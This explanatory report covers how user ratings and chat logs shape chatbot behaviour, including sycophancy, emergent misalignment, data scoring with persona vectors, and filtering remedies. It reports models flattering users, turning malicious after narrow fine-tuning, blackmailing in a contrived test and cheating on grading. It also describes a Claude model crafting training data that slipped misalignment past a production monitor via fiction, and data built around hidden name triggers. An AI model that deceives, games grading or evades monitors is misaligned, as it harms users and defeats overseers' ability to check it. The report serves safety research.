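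Even a small weight on ratings can make a chatbot more flattering if the other rewards favour neither answer. With the main reward at zero, ratings that make up 10 per cent of the total would give the flattering answer a lead of 0.22. With β at 0.1 again, a chatbot that flattered half the time would end up flattering 90 per cent of the time. This matters because Anthropic's preference model was roughly neutral, on average, about answers that take over the user's judgement, and safety rewards protect users only from problems that the company has thought to include.

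Companies can include more of them. Anthropic made a newer Claude model less sycophantic about relationships, so developers can reduce a behaviour that some users reward. This is consistent with the mixed results Williams and colleagues got from general safety data, because they didn't add a reward for avoiding the particular manipulation they had found.

A stronger argument for using ratings is that most people reward good answers. OpenAI says a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Peng and colleagues' reward model performed about as well as conventional ones trained on paid annotators' comparisons, and a chatbot trained with it improved at mathematics, following instructions and writing. But when Liu and colleagues trained two small models simply to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones, some test scores rose and others fell.

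The good sense of the majority is also least useful for judging answers to harmful requests, where it is most needed. Most users never ask for help making a threat, so they never rate an answer to such a request. Paid annotators do rate these answers, because the company decides which answers they see. Annotators can make mistakes too, but the chatbot usually has no information about who they are, so it can't tailor its answers to their weaknesses.

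### Changing how ratings count

A company could give each user one vote on each kind of request, however many answers that user rates. In the worked example, this would bring support for the cruel message back down from 51.8 to 41.5 per cent. Peng and colleagues found that spreading the same amount of data over ten times as many users consistently produced a better reward model, so the change might improve ordinary answers too. But it wouldn't help in the case where mostly the 3 per cent ask for cruel messages, because everyone there already has one vote. It also can't stop a chatbot from treating recognisable users differently, and people who open several accounts would still have several votes.

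Delayed ratings would address a different problem, which is that users may change their minds about a response. Someone who liked an angry draft to his sister might give it a thumbs down a week later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, includes a statement in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in the GPT-4o update. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on users' long-term outcomes, but they have not tested this.

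Many users won't answer a follow-up question, which can skew the results. Suppose 1,000 users sent such a draft, and after a week 600 are glad and 400 regret it. If 10 per cent of the glad users reply but only 5 per cent of the regretful ones do, the company will receive 60 favourable answers and 20 unfavourable ones. It would believe that 75 per cent of users were satisfied, when the true figure is 60 per cent. Asking later also won't help when users still believe something false that the chatbot told them.

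Excluding ratings on sensitive topics would stop users from rewarding help with violence or self-harm, but it would work best for requests that a classifier can identify. A moderation classifier wouldn't normally flag a verdict on someone's husband, yet Claude's distortion rates were among the highest in relationship advice. Exclusion would also discard useful complaints, such as one from a patient who was refused basic information about her medicine. Correcting only the complaints about justified refusals, as Peng and colleagues did, keeps more of that information, but someone has to decide which refusals were justified.

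Excluding a topic from preference training might not prevent harmful behaviour on that topic either. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often spread to others. A chatbot that never trained on ratings of conversations about drugs could still learn from other conversations that agreeing with dependent users gets higher ratings.

Ratings are most reliable when users can check an answer, for example by running code. For advice about other people or risky decisions, a company could use ratings only to choose between answers that have already passed an independent check. That check would have to catch more than obvious harm. In the booking experiment, the filter removed the lies but missed the chatbot's new tendency to talk people out of their trips.

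## Does training on harmful conversations change a model's character, and can filtering prevent it?

Training on harmful text can change how a model behaves on subjects the text never mentions, even when nobody rates the model's replies. Researchers have shown this mostly with data designed for the experiments. The effect was small in one test on ordinary conversations. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on chats written by volunteers, and its malice score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Filtering prevented most of that rise, but it has failed with subtler data.

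### How a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers inside a model to make the replies in the training set more likely, and many different adjustments can do this. A model trained on bad medical advice might learn only to give bad medical advice, or to be a bad adviser on every subject.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, as Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) recount in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), others have since produced it in many model families and sizes, using wrong advice, harmful content and even harmless or unrelated text.

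*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) suggests that models learn the broad lesson because it fits the training data better than the narrow one and better survives small disturbances to the model. A model can learn the narrow lesson, but only if training also penalises it for drifting from its original answers.

The same thing could happen with chats. A model trained on many replies that help users frighten former partners might learn to write threats on request, or to take the user's side against anyone.

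The outcome depends on more than the training text. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage from fine-tuning was broad but uneven across test questions. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

### How strong is the effect?

Some of the measured misalignment may have little to do with harmful text. *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, reports misaligned answers from models trained on odd but harmless preferences. The share of coherent answers counted as misaligned was 5.9 per cent (54 of 918) after training on unusual aesthetic tastes and 4.5 per cent (47 of 1,039) after training on a taste for toilet humour. An earlier study had found 4.0 per cent after training on malicious code.

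The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough. Either training on harmless oddities makes a model worse, or the usual test counts some strange answers as malicious. A study of chat logs would therefore need a comparison model trained on equally unusual but harmless chats. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* recommends such controls, along with checks that the model hasn't simply become less capable.

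The effect can also be easy to reverse. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a model trained on risky financial advice recovered after about 40 good examples. It then seemed immune to a second round of bad advice, but the apparent immunity came from the format of the examples, since the good ones were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers removed this difference, they could misalign the model again.

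Training on flattery seems to affect a model's other behaviour less than training on malice does. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on sycophantic replies raised other kinds of misbehaviour by less than five percentage points. This is reassuring about the many chats in which a chatbot merely agrees with its user, although a model trained on them could still flatter users more.

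If training on harmful conversations does change a model's character, leaving out users' ratings won't solve the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored the training data of open models for sycophancy, including the data for Tülu 3, which comes partly from WildChat. Per example, the fine-tuning text was about as sycophantic as the preference data. The scores measure how strongly the text expresses sycophancy, not how much each kind of data changed the finished model.

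### Scoring a conversation before training on it

A moderation classifier flags offensive text, but a developer choosing training data needs to know how far training on a text would push a particular model towards a trait such as malice or sycophancy. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, introduced a way to estimate this from the model's internal activity.

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the direction for sycophancy, a researcher can have the model answer the same questions twice, once with instructions to flatter and once with instructions not to. Subtracting the average activations for the second set of answers from the average for the first gives this direction, v, which points from ordinary answers towards flattering ones. The researcher can then score any reply by how far its activations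 lie along v.

The score for a training example compares two replies to the same message:

score = v · (activity for the reply in the log − activity for the model's own reply)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Subtracting the model's own reply matters a lot for role-play. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play an adoring girlfriend. The logged reply reaches 6 on the flattery direction, but the model in training would have written a reply that reaches 5.5, so the example scores 0.5 and would change the model little. Another user asks for an opinion of a business plan. The logged reply reaches only 4, but the model's own would have reached 1, so the example scores 3. Training on the business chat would probably increase the model's flattery more than training on the role-play would, even though the role-play reply is more flattering.

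Kowal and colleagues compared this method with two others. One scores only the logged reply and takes less compute. The other, influence functions, is much slower and estimates how the trained model would change if an example counted for more or less. The times in the last column are based on the assumption that time grows in proportion to the number of examples.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Time for a million |
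| --- | --- | --- |
| Score the logged reply only | 57 seconds | 16 hours |
| Subtract the model's own reply | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 13 days |

To test the scores, researchers mixed good and bad examples in equal parts, ranked them by score, and trained small models on different selections. Removing the highest-scoring examples greatly reduced malice. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make a model more malicious than training on everything. With insecure code, training on the full set produced a malice score near 1, and training on a selected part produced a score about ten times as high.

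*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar concentration of influence. Training on one selection of 5 per cent of the bad examples made up to 60 per cent of a model's answers misaligned, while another selection of the same size made only 20 per cent misaligned. The share of a log that a classifier flags is therefore a poor guide to how much training on the log would change a model, since a few hundred flagged conversations might have more effect than thousands of others with the same label.

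Scoring the logged reply takes little compute, but it sometimes failed completely to find the bad examples when they were mistakes in school mathematics. A wrong sum contains nothing malicious, so it doesn't lie along a direction for malice, although training on many wrong sums can still affect that trait. Influence functions worked better because they estimate the effect of training instead of the tone of the text.

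### Filtering real conversations

Kowal and colleagues also tried their methods on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees. People wrote both sides of these conversations, so they are not usage logs. Between 2 and 3 per cent of the messages are toxic, which is close to the 3.08 per cent of user turns that OpenAI's classifier flagged in LMSYS-Chat-1M, though the measures differ.

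The researchers started with a model that had no training as an assistant:

| Training data | Malice score | Conversation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
| The 5 per cent that scored as safest | 0.8 | 67 |

The cheapest method selected the 5 per cent in the last row. It prevented about 83 per cent of the rise in malice (1.5 of 1.8 points) without any loss of conversational skill. Part of the benefit could come from training on less data, because the malice score generally rose as the researchers added conversations. Still, a developer with a large log can apparently be very selective about which conversations to train on.

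All these malice scores are low, and a rise of under two points would be hard for a user to notice. Training on companion-app logs with far more sexual or violent content could have a larger effect, and so could training on only the longest chats from ordinary logs.

### When the filter removes the wrong thing

Filtering often works badly on the data that large companies use. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind investigate the source of three unwanted traits in a fine-tuned version of Gemini. The model expressed negative emotions, got confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

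The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the "teacher", the model that had written the replies in the training data. For some small sets of prompts, having another teacher write new replies removed both traits, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. This may be because the original teacher's remaining replies still carried faint traces of the traits, while the new replies gave the model a different example to follow. Engels and Nanda say they don't know which features of the data pass on the traits after filtering.

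A model trained on a usage log learns from the chatbot that answered the users. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains replies from 25 models, so a model trained on it as it stands may pick up habits from several of them, including habits that no filter is designed to detect.

### Data built to pass the screen

Two studies from Anthropic in late 2026 show how far filtering can fail when someone designs the data to evade it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, which Claude could practise against. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

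If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts would give an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. People who write stories with a chatbot aren't trying to misalign its successor, and they don't see a training monitor's results for their chats. The study therefore doesn't show that ordinary role-play misaligns models, but it does show that such a monitor is weakest on fiction, which makes up about a third of the English conversations in the first WildChat release.

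*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding harmless examples can strengthen the effect of bad ones. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English.

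With only Michael's lists, training can't tell whether the German goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers, and it mostly attributes it to the task. The ordinary lists contain the same task without the hidden influence, so the name becomes the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula for the share of the trait that the model picks up:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + c ÷ p + c ÷ (a + q × n))

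Here p is the number of bad examples, n is the number of harmless ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the harmless examples resemble the bad ones. The constant a sets how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task, and c sets how hard it is to link the trait to the name. With 5,000 bad examples and the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), the share is 3 per cent with no harmless examples, 37 per cent with 1,000 very similar ones and 76 per cent with 100,000. If the harmless examples are unrelated to the bad ones, the share stays at 3 per cent however many there are.

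They also tested misbehaviour, using 970 examples of everyday tasks. In the bad examples, the assistant cheated under an instruction to care only about passing the grading. In the harmless ones, it answered normally under a standard instruction. A model trained only on the cheating examples gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time under the grading instruction. When 20 per cent of the training examples involved cheating, the rate was 15.7 per cent. That model's rate under the standard instruction was 4.5 per cent, so testing it with only that instruction would have revealed nothing wrong.

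A usage log could contain a similar contrast by accident. If one popular character appeared almost only in abusive role-plays, and thousands of friendly role-plays featured other characters, a model might learn to be abusive whenever that character's name came up. A filter that judges each conversation by itself can't detect this pattern, because it depends on the other conversations in the training set.

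But Clarke and colleagues built their data so that every bad example shared a feature that no harmless example had. When they removed the names, the German disappeared completely. One of their models also needed about 500 bad examples before it learned anything. Harmful requests in a real log come from many users and cover many subjects, so most will share no such feature. The most likely exceptions are the near-identical scenes that the most prolific users produce. The study's language models were also small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

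### Can toxic text be useful?

A model trained without toxic language may be harder to correct. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters from scratch on clean web text, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests.

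| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. Training on toxic text made the model more toxic if it was left uncorrected, but less toxic after any of the corrections tested. Li and colleagues found that the model exposed to 4chan had a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. Strong steering damaged the model's general command of language, but weak steering of the 4chan model left it less toxic and more fluent than strong steering of the clean model. Once toxic text exceeded 10 per cent of the training data, adding more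 made the steered models worse again.

This result concerns the first stage of training, on general text. It doesn't justify fine-tuning a chatbot on abusive replies, because fine-tuning teaches it how to answer. Companies could keep toxic text in the first stage and filter strictly in the second. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also suggests that filtering the first stage matters less, since it gave only marginal gains that largely disappeared after later training.

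Strict filtering of chats also has drawbacks. About 40 per cent of the story requests in WildStories are explicit, so dropping them all would remove a lot of fiction, much of it about invented adults. A keyword filter could also remove people's own accounts of racism or homophobia, and slurs that a group uses about itself. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering made models worse at recognising toxicity, which is a problem for anyone building a moderation classifier.

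### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Extra work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove examples | Score every conversation once | Misses subtle data and discards useful requests |
| Rewrite replies, keep requests | Generate new replies with a trusted model | Copies the trusted model's faults |
| Steer during training | Find the relevant internal features, then train again | Needs experts and access to the model's internals |
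| Test the trained model | Run tests at several points in training | Misses behaviour that the tests don't trigger |

Removing examples from the training data is the easiest remedy, and a better criterion for choosing them can make it more effective. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has a language model judge whether training on many replies like a given one would contribute to misalignment. This criterion covers evasive or sycophantic replies, which an ordinary moderation classifier would let through.

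Rewriting a chatbot's replies takes more computing time than deleting the conversations, but it preserves what people really ask, including the requests a chatbot most needs to learn to handle. Zheng and colleagues suggested regenerating the answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M to improve their quality. In the timings above, having a small model write its own replies added at most 85 seconds per 1,000 examples. At that rate, replacing the replies in the dataset's 54,427 flagged conversations would take under an hour and a half. A larger model and longer chats would take more time, but still little compared with training a commercial model. For flagged chats, rewriting therefore looks better than deletion, provided the new replies come from a model whose habits the developer wants to pass on.

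Steering during training requires much more preparation. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) starts with a deliberately misaligned copy of the model. Researchers compare the copy with the original, identify the internal features that cause the bad behaviour, and repeat the fine-tuning with a penalty on those features. This method suits a company that must train on risky material and already employs people who study how models work internally.

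Correcting a model after training is easier than preventing the harm, but less effective. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty lowered the rate only to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further fine-tuning on good examples worked better than steering but still left much of the harm.

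Developers who test a model at intervals during training can stop before the harm appears. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learning to write insecure code had mastered an average of 93 per cent of the task before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping early would have avoided 71 per cent of the cases of misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. Developers who train on chats may find it harder to decide when to stop, because there is no single skill to measure.

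Tests reveal misbehaviour only if they resemble the situations in which it occurs. A company that trains a model on role-play should therefore test it both with ordinary questions and in role-play, using opening messages from the same log. The company doesn't have to guess the exact trigger. When Clarke and colleagues replaced their grading instruction with a similar one that the model had never seen, 9.5 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 5 per cent before training.
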